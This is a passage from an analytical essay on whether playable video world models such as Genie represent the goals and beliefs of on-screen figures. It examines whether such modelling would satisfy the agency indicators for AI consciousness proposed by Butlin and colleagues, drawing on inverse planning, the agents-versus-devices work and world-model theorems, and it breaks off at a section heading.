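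A simpler experiment, needing only access to the controls, would be to place a character beside a wall and repeatedly choose the code for "right". The encoder would probably have labelled blocked presses as no movement, so the dynamics model would have had few training examples of that code paired with a wall in the way. If the character walked through the wall, the code would amount to an instruction to shift the character to the right. If the wall stopped the character, the code would work more like an attempt to move, which the scene can block.

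## What modelling something as an agent requires

To model something as an agent, a system has to predict the thing's behaviour from its goals, and sometimes from its beliefs. A representation that supports such predictions is an *agent model*. If a character stops at a wall while the user keeps choosing "right", the simulator is treating the character as a solid body, but it may still represent nothing about why anyone would want to go right.

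### Effects, bodies, goals and beliefs

A simulator could represent the figures on its screen more or less richly. Each row of the table below adds something to the representation above it, and the last column gives behaviour that the simpler representation would get wrong.

| What the system represents | A typical prediction | Behaviour that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect | This code shifts these pixels to the left | The picture changes in the same way whenever the code occurs |
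| A body under control | The figure moves left unless something is in the way | Walls stop the figure, and other things on the screen ignore the command |
| A thing with goals | It will take whichever route leads to the key | When one route closes, it takes another to the same place |
| A thing with beliefs and a viewpoint | It will look for the key where it last saw it | It goes to the wrong place after somebody moves the key behind its back |

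Goals are harder to detect than bodies because a single movement rarely reveals a goal. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, a study of 12-month-olds, lists cues that infants may use to interpret unfamiliar actions as goal-directed, including self-propelled movement and equifinality, which means reaching the same end in different ways. Self-propelled movement is weak evidence, since a wind-up toy moves by itself. Equifinality is stronger evidence, because a list of the thing's past movements doesn't predict a route it has never taken.

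Infants seem to make such predictions early. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move efficiently towards something. When the surroundings changed, the babies expected the shape to take the most efficient route now available. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants can do this using only the shape's surroundings, goal and actions, without attributing beliefs to it.

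A figure's beliefs matter for predicting its behaviour only when they differ from the facts. If it can see everything that matters, "it will go where the key is" and "it will go where it thinks the key is" predict the same behaviour. Gameplay video contains few cases where these predictions differ for the player, who sees the same screen that the video records. A player can still be wrong about a disguised trap or about what is off-screen. Enemies provide clearer cases, such as a guard who is facing away when the player's character creeps past.

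### Working backwards from a path to a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the strategy of predicting something from its beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*. It means treating the thing "as if it were a rational agent", a phrase of Dennett's that Orseau, McGill and Legg quote in a paper discussed below. The relevant alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the thing's construction and the laws of physics. We could describe a thrown stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would still need Newton's laws to explain why it follows a parabola.

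Baker and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Planning takes a goal and the surroundings and produces actions. Their method, *inverse planning*, runs this backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

How probable a goal is, given someone's actions, depends on how likely the goal was before they moved and how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way in these surroundings. To calculate the second, Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose the lowest-cost route. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the expected total cost of reaching the goal after choosing that action. A larger β means the person chooses lower-cost actions more consistently.

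Suppose a character stands in front of a wall and is equally likely to want a key or a flag. The key is on the ground behind the wall, and the flag is on a high ledge beyond it. The character can go through a tunnel or climb over the wall. The number of steps to each object by each route is as follows.

| Goal | Through the tunnel | Over the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 4 | 8 |
| Flag | 7 | 5 |

The character climbs. With β = 1, somebody who wanted the key would climb with probability e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02, and somebody who wanted the flag would climb with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.88. Since the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the character wants the flag is now

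0.88 / (0.88 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

If the tunnel is blocked and the character makes exactly the same movements, the probability of the flag stays at 0.5, because any player would have to climb, whatever they wanted. The climb was evidence only because the character had turned down a shortcut to the key. A less consistent player would also provide weaker evidence. With the tunnel open and β = 0.5, the probability of the flag is 0.86.

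People seem to reason in much the same way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving around a grid towards one of three marked goals, told them that the dot was an intelligent alien, and paused the animations to ask which goal the alien was after. A wall in the middle of the grid was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people gave a lower probability to the goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

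Baker and colleagues compared four models with these judgements. One assumed a single fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal before the final goal. The fourth was a shortcut that used only the most recent movement and picked whatever object the dot had just moved towards. The model with changing goals fitted best in this experiment. But Baker and colleagues point out that the shortcut and inverse planning make similar predictions for many everyday movements, and they had to include more complicated paths to tell the two apart. A network trained on video could likewise appear to infer goals when it has only learned that things tend to keep moving in the same direction.

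These models assume that the alien can see the whole maze, so they attribute goals to it but not separate beliefs. Baker and colleagues sketch an extension in which beliefs depend on what the agent could perceive. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes later inverse-planning models that match people's inferences about beliefs, preferences, costs and habits.

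### Telling an agent from a device

Inverse planning starts from the assumption that the moving thing is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked whether that assumption is justified in the first place. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A *device* description says directly which output follows which input, while an *agent* description says what the system is trying to achieve and derives its outputs from that. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

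P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two families of descriptions assign to the behaviour, averaged over the members of each family.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on the square in front of it and its previous move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons and occasionally made a mistake. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each family, devices or agents, assigned to the triangle's movements, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

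| Movement of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

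For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. A triangle that pursued its goal clumsily still counted as an agent, because no simple device rule explained the detour better. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because the calculation allowed goals to change. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.14, worse than its device score.

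The list did not include "wants to avoid walls" as a goal for the triangle that turned at walls, and a rule for turning explains its movement well enough. The result therefore depends on the descriptions the observer starts with, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. It doesn't depend on whether the system plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that picks moves directly from the position. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of what the network does than its full mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

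Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it were trying to stop the water. They also note that when there are only a few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no choice, every description is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

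They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. The rock fails this test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but there is ice, and 25% of the time it slips the wrong way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

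0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Trying to go right succeeds 70% of the time and trying to go left succeeds 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, trying to go left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will switch. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. If both changes happen together, right is again the better choice. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do well in the first and last cases, so researchers need the other two to discover that it isn't adapting.

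The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example over repeated trials. Under this requirement, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most AI players the same way. The training process adapts to a changed game, but the finished player, whose parameters no longer change, generally does not.

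That verdict is about whether a system is an agent, but a system can model an agent without being one. For example, an inverse-planning program can predict who wants the flag without wanting it itself.

### What Genie's training asks for

The people in Genie's training videos would pass all these tests, since they would look for another route if a ladder disappeared. Whether Genie models them as agents depends on whether that would help with its training task.

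For the latent action model, it wouldn't. When the character starts up the wall, the encoder sees that it has moved up, and the decoder needs only that information to draw the next frame. A player who wants the key and a player who wants the flag produce the same code. The reason is general: a goal affects the screen only by affecting which buttons the player presses. If a is the player's full input and g is the goal, then

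p(o′ | o, a, g) = p(o′ | o, a)

Once the network has the current scene o and the input, the player's goal adds nothing to its prediction of the next frame, o′. A latent action model can therefore make this prediction perfectly without any variable for goals.

The same equation applies to the dynamics model, with the exceptions described in the section on players' habits. Knowing the goal could improve the prediction where eight codes fail to capture the whole input, or where a player's choice is a clue to what lies off screen. But Genie's memory of sixteen frames covers only 1.6 seconds of video, and a player who runs to the right for that long could have almost any goal in a platform game. People in the maze experiments were usually unsure about the goal early in a path and grew more confident as they saw more of it.

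A network that has to predict the player's choice, by contrast, would benefit from knowing the goal. At the wall with the open tunnel, an observer who doesn't know the goal should expect a climb with a probability of about 0.45, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the goal reduces this to 0.33 bits on average. Training a latent policy on such footage would therefore reward it for working out the goal from earlier frames, if those frames contained any evidence of it. Training gave no such reward to the latent policy of Bruce and colleagues, because its expert always played the same game with the same objective. A policy that learned "run right and jump over gaps" would do as well as one that learned "get to the coin", as long as nobody moved the coin.

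Two surveys describe simulators in a way that fits this analysis. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that video models learn by passively observing large amounts of data, without a policy model. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an environment that responds to interventions without explicitly modelling the decisions behind them, but it also lists the goals of agents within the environment among the things a world model encodes. These are definitions rather than measurements, but they usefully distinguish the player's decisions, which a simulator receives as input, from those of all the other agents, which it has to generate.

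### Characters that nobody steers

When an enemy turns around, the user hasn't chosen a code for that movement, so the dynamics model has to generate it from earlier frames. A model of the enemy is more useful for this than a model of the player. If a playable simulator contains agent models, they are therefore more likely to be of the on-screen figures that nobody controls, contrary to the intuition behind the argument about absent players.

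Most enemies in platform games can be predicted without modelling them as agents. Many walk until they reach a wall or a ledge and then turn round, which is almost exactly the movement that Orseau and colleagues found easier to describe as a device. An enemy that chases the character is closer to the borderline. On open ground, the reaction "move towards the character" and the goal "catch the character" predict the same movement. If there is a pit between the enemy and the character, a reactive enemy walks into it, while one with a goal goes around. If the programmers of the original games wrote mostly reactive enemies, a simulator that learned goals for them would be adding goals that the games didn't contain.

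People in video are harder to predict than such enemies, and people in conversation are harder still. According to Google DeepMind, characters in Genie 4 can speak with the user and with each other. The Indian Express reports that the characters adapt their conversations when users type prompts. A sensible reply usually depends on what the speaker wants and what the other person already knows, so a system that could generate such replies for any character would probably benefit from representing goals and beliefs.

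Gemini helps to run the scenes, so a character who seems to pursue a goal may be acting out Gemini's plan. The Indian Express compares Gemini's role to that of a director who plans steps and checks frames. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that it adjusts its plan when a user steps in. In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan, which Genie 4 received as text captions while it was generating the scene. These descriptions don't settle which component chooses a character's words. Google DeepMind also lists accurate simulation of interactions between users and several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

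Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about physics in video generators. If a text prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple falls, we can't tell whether the network has learned how objects fall or followed the prompt. With Genie 4, the prompt may come from Gemini.

*WorldGuide* (2026) shows how completely the two jobs can come apart. This system generates videos of tasks being carried out, using a planner and a video generator:

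aₜ ~ π(· | g, xₜ, hₜ)  and  xₜ₊₁ = f(aₜ, xₜ, Mₜ)

The planner π receives the goal g, the current clip xₜ and a short history hₜ of earlier clips and actions, then chooses the next action or ends the video. The generator f receives the action, the current clip and its memory Mₜ of earlier clips. The finished video shows somebody working towards a goal, although the goal was never an input to the generator.

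Adding a second player doesn't necessarily give a simulator more reason to model minds either. *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) simulates *Minecraft* and generates the views of two players at once. Its dataset contains 12.64 million frames collected from scripted programs that built houses, fought and chased each other. The programs had goals, but the simulator receives both players' actions as input, so it doesn't need to predict whether one will attack the other. A simulator that received only one player's actions would have to predict the opponent's next move, so a model of the opponent's aims would be more useful to it. *Solaris* does have to predict what the game's animals and monsters will do, because it isn't given their actions. Savva and colleagues describe these creatures as random features of the environment that the model must separate from what the players cause.

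*Solaris* does represent something about each player's viewpoint, because it has to draw what that player can see. Savva and colleagues tested this by having one player turn away from the other and then back, while the other stood still and kept watching. A separate AI model judged whether the right things appeared in view, and *Solaris* passed 62.5% of these trials. When both players turned away from each other, it passed 37.5%. Savva and colleagues explain that the model loses track of the players' shared surroundings once neither can see the other. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can work out what each player sees, not that it uses this to predict what the player will do, because the player's actions are given to it as input.

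### Looking for goals inside a network

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a network uses goals, so researchers also look at its internal states. The best-known examples come from language models. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that training a network to continue text by many different people encourages it to infer what a particular writer believes and wants, because this helps it predict the next words. His argument parallels the one about the latent policy at the wall, since a language model has to predict the writer's choices without being given them.

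In work published in 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a language model on written records of chess games, which listed the moves but not the players' ratings. A probe could estimate a player's strength from the model's internal state, and altering that state changed how well the model played. So the model had stored information about the players and used it. But skill is different from a goal, and a network can represent how reliably a player finds good moves without representing that both players want to win.

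Work on video models has so far concentrated on physics. Earlier research used linear probes to find the direction of movement encoded inside VideoMAE, a network that turns video into internal descriptions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this by altering those descriptions while the network is running. Direction of movement belongs at the bottom of the scale, with effects and bodies, though the same technique could in principle be applied to goals.

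*IntentVLM* (2026) does recover intentions from video, but it was designed to. One part of the system generates candidate goals for the person in a clip, and another selects the goal that best explains the person's actions. This resembles inverse planning, with trained networks in place of the planner and the explicit probabilities. It suggests that videos contain enough evidence for a network to infer goals, but it doesn't show whether a network trained only to generate the next frame would learn to do so.

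No one seems to have published a probe for players' goals or intentions in Genie or in any simulator that learns latent actions the same way, though the literature is large and an isolated result may exist. So far, there is no direct evidence for or against the claim that such systems represent goals.

### An experiment that separates goals from movements

The wall and the tunnel suggest how to get such evidence. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) uses an inferred goal to predict what somebody will do when the constraints around them change. The same test could apply to a simulator, provided that the figure makes identical movements in every condition.

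The researchers would first train a small simulator of Genie's type on games in which computer-controlled figures pursue different objects, such as keys and flags. It would need a longer memory than Genie's sixteen frames and no language model to direct the scene. The user would steer one character, and the test would concern another that nobody steers. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The simulator receives a clip in which the figure ignores an open tunnel and climbs the wall, with the flag on the high ledge and the key on the ground behind.
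2. It receives a second clip with the same movements, but with the key and the flag swapped, so that the climb now points to the key.
3. It receives a third clip, again with the same movements and with the flag on the ledge, but with the tunnel blocked.
4. After each clip, the figure arrives in a new room, with a key at one end and a flag at the other, and the simulator generates what it does next.

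A simulator that had stored only the figure's movements would make the same prediction after every clip. One that had learned to infer goals would send the figure to the flag after the first clip and to the key after the second. The third clip guards against a shortcut that Baker and colleagues tested, which is to assume that the figure's goal is whatever it last moved towards. A simulator using this shortcut would still favour the flag, whereas one using inverse planning would give the two objects equal chances. The researchers would also need to vary the artwork and swap the ends of the room, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by learning that climbers turn left.

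If the figure passed, researchers could probe the network's hidden layers for the inferred goal. Changing the encoded goal from "flag" to "key" should then send the figure to the other end of the room, which would meet the requirement that the system uses the information it carries. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a small simulator might have seen too few examples of figures with different goals.

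Researchers could use the same test for players, but not through ordinary play, because the user's choices would replace the predictions they want to see. They would have to train a latent policy on the simulator's codes and test its predictions in the new room, or probe the dynamics model directly. Given the equation for the next frame, the latent policy seems more likely to pass than the dynamics model.

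To test for beliefs, the researchers could let the figure see the key, turn the figure away, and have the user's character carry the key to the opposite end of the room. A simulator that had learned only about goals would send the figure to the key's new position. To send the figure to the old position, the simulator would need a record of what the figure had seen, separate from its record of where things are.

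## Modelling agency and the agency conditions for consciousness

If a simulator passed the test with the wall and the tunnel, predicting a figure's behaviour from the figure's goals, it would contain an agent model. The argument about absent players must then get from containing an agent model to partly meeting an agency condition for consciousness. Whether that step works depends on the exact wording of the conditions.

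### What the indicators require

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) surveyed neuroscientific theories of consciousness and derived from them 14 indicator properties, three of which concern agency. They adopted computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, as a working hypothesis.

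AE-1, "agency", is "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". It counts for more if the system also shows "flexible responsiveness to competing goals", as an animal does when it weighs hunger against thirst. Most of the theories in the survey refer to agency in some way. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, for example, locates experience in a midbrain model of the animal in its surroundings, which the brain uses to select actions. Competing goals matter because an animal needs a common scale to weigh them, and some researchers suggest that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience is that scale.

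A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that senses and acts, which would include a thermostat. Butlin and colleagues therefore add three conditions. The system's outputs must affect its later inputs, it must select outputs because they bring a goal closer, and it must have learned to do so. They take the learning condition from Dretske. A thermostat switches on the heater because an engineer wired it that way, whereas a rat presses a lever because pressing it has been rewarded.

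AE-2, "embodiment", has two parts. The system must model output-input contingencies, at least some of which are systematic, and it must use the model to perceive things or to control what it does. An output-input contingency is a way that a system's actions change what it receives next. If you turn your head 10 degrees to the right, the scene should shift 10 degrees to the left. If a bird shifts 13 degrees to the left, the extra 3 degrees must come from the bird's own movement. Working this out requires predicting the effect of your head turn, and a system that can do this distinguishes itself from its surroundings, at least implicitly. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that keeping track of such effects is part of having a perspective, which consciousness requires. According to the related sensorimotor theory, seeing consists in exercising practical knowledge of how movement changes what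 reaches the eyes. The same kind of prediction helps to control a limb, because the brain can correct a reach before slower signals from the arm arrive.

AE-2 does not require a physical body. A system that controls a figure in a virtual world can qualify, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the indicator as the ability to tell changes the system causes from changes the world causes.

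HOT-3 comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, a higher-order theory according to which consciousness depends on a mind representing its own states. Activity in the brain's visual areas can come from the world, from imagination or from random noise. The theory's proponents suggest that an automatic mechanism marks some of this activity as reliable, and that the resulting perceptions are conscious. They think this mechanism feeds directly into the system that forms beliefs and chooses actions, which would explain why conscious perceptions are so hard to disbelieve. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. HOT-3 is therefore "agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system", with a strong disposition to update beliefs based on the monitoring mechanism's output. Any system that has HOT-3 also has AE-1.

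Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of them is a better candidate, and that some may add little on their own. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, hold that a being incapable of any action could conceivably have experiences. If they are right, agency isn't necessary for consciousness.

### Whose outputs and whose goals

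AE-1 concerns the goals a system itself pursues, AE-2 the effects of its own outputs, and HOT-3 its own beliefs and actions. Genie's codes, however, represent someone else's actions. Concluding that Genie partly meets one of these conditions because it models agency requires assuming that a model of another's agency contains part of what it is to have agency.

A chess commentator who never plays could predict every move of every game. She would have to represent that White wants to trade queens and that Black is preparing an attack, but she wouldn't have to care who wins. She would have goals of her own, such as being right, but she would have those even if she commented on the weather instead. So a system can model an agent, however accurately, without having that agent's goals.

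The best reply is that a commentator who knows what a grandmaster would do in every position could play like a grandmaster just by making those moves. Karvonen's language model, which learned chess from written game records, plays this way, because the move it predicts is also the move it makes. On this view, modelling a player and being one would use nearly the same mechanisms.

Playing the moves you predict differs from playing to win when the modelled player blunders. Suppose the commentator is predicting the moves of a beginner who is about to lose a rook. If she sits down and plays the moves she predicts, she loses the rook. If she plays to win, she uses the same knowledge to avoid losing it. Karvonen could make his model play better or worse by altering its estimate of the player's skill, which fits a model that matches a player's level better than one that tries to win. The reply does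 show that a good model of players would save an engineer most of the work of building a player. But AE-1 depends on why a system selects its outputs, and a system that copies a blunder isn't choosing that move in order to win.

A second comparison is with a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. By analogy, simulated agency wouldn't be agency. Functionalists have a good answer, which is that wetness depends on water, but agency may depend only on how a system processes information, as adding does. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee (2026), in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, also argue that simulated water would be wet for anyone inside the simulation. Since the indicators rest on functionalism, anyone who uses them can't dismiss a simulated agent merely because it is simulated.

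This answer applies only if the simulation reproduces the process in question. A storm simulation calculates pressure, temperature and wind, and the rain follows from them. Genie receives the player's choice as a code and calculates what happens on the screen, like a storm simulation in which somebody types in the wind. The simulator does not have to reproduce the perceiving, wanting and deciding that led the player to jump.

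The functionalist answer is stronger for characters that no player controls. If the dynamics model generated an enemy's next step through something like seeing the hero, wanting to catch him and choosing a route, a functionalist might conclude that an agent was present, but that agent would be the enemy. Just as a computer that simulates a storm doesn't have low air pressure, a simulator that contained a goal-directed enemy wouldn't thereby have the enemy's goals.

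### Generated frames as the next input

Genie's outputs do come back as inputs. During play, it generates each new frame from past frames, including those it generated itself. If it draws the character a step too far to the left, the next frame starts from that mistake.

This loop is an output-input contingency, but a trivial one, since the next input contains the last output. Genie also had no chance to learn it. During training, the dynamics model received past frames from the recorded video, with some tokens hidden, whatever it had predicted a step earlier, so its predictions never affected its later inputs. Butlin and colleagues raise the same difficulty about PaLM-E, a language model that can direct a robot. Its developers trained its parts separately, so the complete system was never trained on the effects of its outputs on the surroundings. If developers also trained a simulator on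 frames it had generated itself, to stop errors from piling up, it could learn how its own mistakes tend to grow. Such a simulator would be a more serious candidate for modelling the loop.

Genie does model another contingency in detail, the one between a code and the next frame. A network in an animal that did this for the animal's own movements would be called a forward model, and AE-2 is largely about forward models. But Genie's codes come from the user during play, and during training they are the encoder's guesses about what a player did. Butlin and colleagues consider networks that predict video from a system's own outputs, which come closer to AE-2 than Genie does. They conclude that such prediction isn't sufficient, because the system must also use its model to make sense of changes that its outputs don't explain.

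In the example of the turning head, this requires a predicted shift of 10 degrees, an observed shift of 13 and the difference of 3. During play, Genie has only the prediction, which becomes the next frame, so there is never a difference. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, includes a similar indicator, which requires an AI system to be surprised when its actions don't have their usual effects. A simulator can't be surprised in this way during play, because it receives no outside observations that could contradict its frames.

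Training adjusts the networks' parameters using the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. It doesn't separate the part of that difference caused by the player from the part the game produced by itself. In the linear analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the loss depended only on the sum of the two parts.

A defender's strongest point is that Butlin and colleagues deliberately defined AE-2 by what happens inside a system. Two systems could perform the same computations while only one of them affected its surroundings, so for a functionalist the surroundings can't make the difference. A system could therefore meet AE-2 while wrongly representing itself as having a body. The defender can add that Genie computes the same thing whether it chose a code or a user did, so the source of the code shouldn't matter.

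An embodied agent differs from Genie internally. In the agent, some process selects the command before the forward model receives it, and the resulting prediction goes back to a process that perceives or controls. Genie has no process that selects the code or uses the generated frame for perception or control, so it is like a forward model taken out of an agent. Having this useful component is only a little progress towards AE-2. The Go program AlphaGo used a model of how moves change the board to choose its own moves, and Butlin and colleagues count it as an agent but not as embodied.

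Genie is further from meeting HOT-3, which requires a mechanism that marks some perceptions as reliable and a general system that acts on beliefs. Genie treats a user's photograph and the frames it has since generated the same way, as past frames from which to predict the next one.

### Prediction loss as feedback

Genie's training procedure compared the model's predictions with real frames and corrected the model, which is feedback in the ordinary sense. Whether it is feedback in the sense of AE-1 depends on the role of consequences.

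Any training procedure pushes a network towards some desired relation between inputs and outputs. Butlin and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning this relation is desirable because the outputs lead to reward over many steps of interaction. The system learns by being sensitive to the effects of its outputs, and they argue that this is enough for the basic form of AE-1. Genie's predictions did not affect the frames it received during training. If it drew frame 7 badly, its error rose, but it still predicted frame 8 from the recorded frames.

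Suppose instead that developers let a simulator generate whole sessions, choosing the codes as well as the frames, and rewarded it for sessions that a second network found easy to predict. It could learn to lead the character into a dark cave where nothing moves, because every later frame would then be easy to predict. Choosing a boring path for that reason would be selecting outputs to pursue a goal, even if the goal is odd. Genie could not have gained anything this way in training, because the recording had already fixed what came next.

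Bandit systems learn from reward, but their outputs don't affect their next inputs. Butlin and colleagues mention them as a possible exception to the claim that reinforcement learning produces agents. Genie is further from agency than a bandit, because it was trained by comparing each prediction with the right answer and was never rewarded for choosing one option over another.

Genie stops learning once training ends, but this counts less against it. Butlin and colleagues accept systems as agents because reinforcement learning produced them, and don't require them to keep learning in use. Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter on this point, because it requires a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change, and a trained player generally doesn't.

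### When a latent policy picks the codes

Developers could replace the user with a latent policy, the network that predicts which code a player would choose. The policy would select a code based on each generated frame, and the dynamics model would use that code to generate the next frame, so the simulator could run without a user. The table shows how the case for the indicators changes as developers add parts.

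| Arrangement | Its choices affect what it receives next | It pursues goals learned from feedback | It uses a model of its outputs' effects in perception or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie with a user | Only through its own frames | No | No |
| Genie with a policy that imitates players | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Genie with a policy that practised for reward | Yes | Yes | Unknown without looking inside |
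| The same, with a policy that predicts each frame and corrects its movements when the prediction fails | Yes | Yes | Yes, arguably |

The imitating policy is a doubtful agent for the same reason as the part of the PaLM-E system that turns instructions into robot movements, which learned by copying people who controlled robots. Butlin and colleagues see a case for calling this part an agent, because it learns what progress towards a goal looks like and adjusts its outputs to match. But they object that it never learns how its outputs change its inputs, so it can't produce an output because it expects a certain result. The same case and objection apply to the latent policy of Bruce and colleagues. The dynamics model beside it contains information about what each code does, but the policy doesn't use it.

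Developers could connect the policy and the dynamics model by having the policy look ahead. With eight codes, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose the next four moves. The system could generate the video for each and pick the best, much as AlphaGo searched through possible moves. But picking the best requires a score, such as the distance to the flag, and neither the codes nor the dynamics model supplies one. Alternatively, developers could train the policy with rewards inside the simulator, as Schmidt and Jiang trained theirs in the real game. Developers would have to add the goal in both cases.

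Reward alone may still not produce embodiment. Butlin and colleagues discuss a virtual rodent, a simulated body with 38 degrees of freedom that a network learned to control by reinforcement learning. The network plausibly had the means to model the effects of its movements. But the rodent's world changed only when it acted, and a repertoire of standard movements such as running and jumping might have been enough for its tasks. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether it relied on such a model. An unattended game would be a better training environment in one respect, because enemies move by themselves and a policy trained there would have to distinguish their effects from its own.

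In these arrangements the policy is the obvious candidate for agency, and the simulator is its environment. One could also count the two as a single system, just as we count a dreaming brain as one system even though it produces both the pursuer and the dreamer's flight. On that view, the simulator would be part of an agent, but only because of the policy and its goal, and Genie as Bruce and colleagues built it has neither.

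### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent capable of reaching a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its surroundings. If the converse were also true, a good simulator would have to contain an agent.

In their setup, an environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, the agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as getting the key and then opening the door, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. It may be imperfect, but for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success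 must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

A world model here is an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem guarantees that one can work out such an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof recovers probabilities from an agent's choices between bets. Suppose a capable agent is on the same ice as the mouse, where steps to the right succeed 75% of the time. It will attempt 100 steps to the right, and its first action commits it to one of two goals. Action A commits it to at most 60 successes, and action B to more than 60. It should choose B, since about 75 steps will succeed. If we change 60 to 90, it should choose A. By trying every number, we find that it switches near 75, so we can estimate the probability as about 0.75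 without looking inside the agent.

The estimate gets better as the goals get longer. With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.020 for depth 1,001. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. They tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, yet the recovered models still improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

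*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. This version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would do at least half as well as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals offering just two alternatives are enough. He points out that, oddly, an agent in a partly hidden environment can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals are about the real states of the environment. If the goals were about the agent's observations instead, the best agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world.

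None of this shows that a simulator contains an agent. Even if an agent needs a world model, a world model need not contain an agent. On the ice, the complete world model is a short table with entries such as 0.75 and 0.25. A mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that is afraid of it can use the same table, and they will step in opposite directions. Richens and colleagues place their theorem alongside two other results that fit this example. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse planning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. A world model alone therefore determines neither a goal nor a policy.

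The theorem does suggest that the people playing in Genie's training videos had probably learned how a game worked insofar as they could reach many different goals in it, although real players and games satisfy the assumptions only roughly. Genie also learned how such games work, from their play, but without having to reach any goals. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. So even for a capable agent, the theorem doesn't establish the second part of AE-2.

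### Theories that start from the world model

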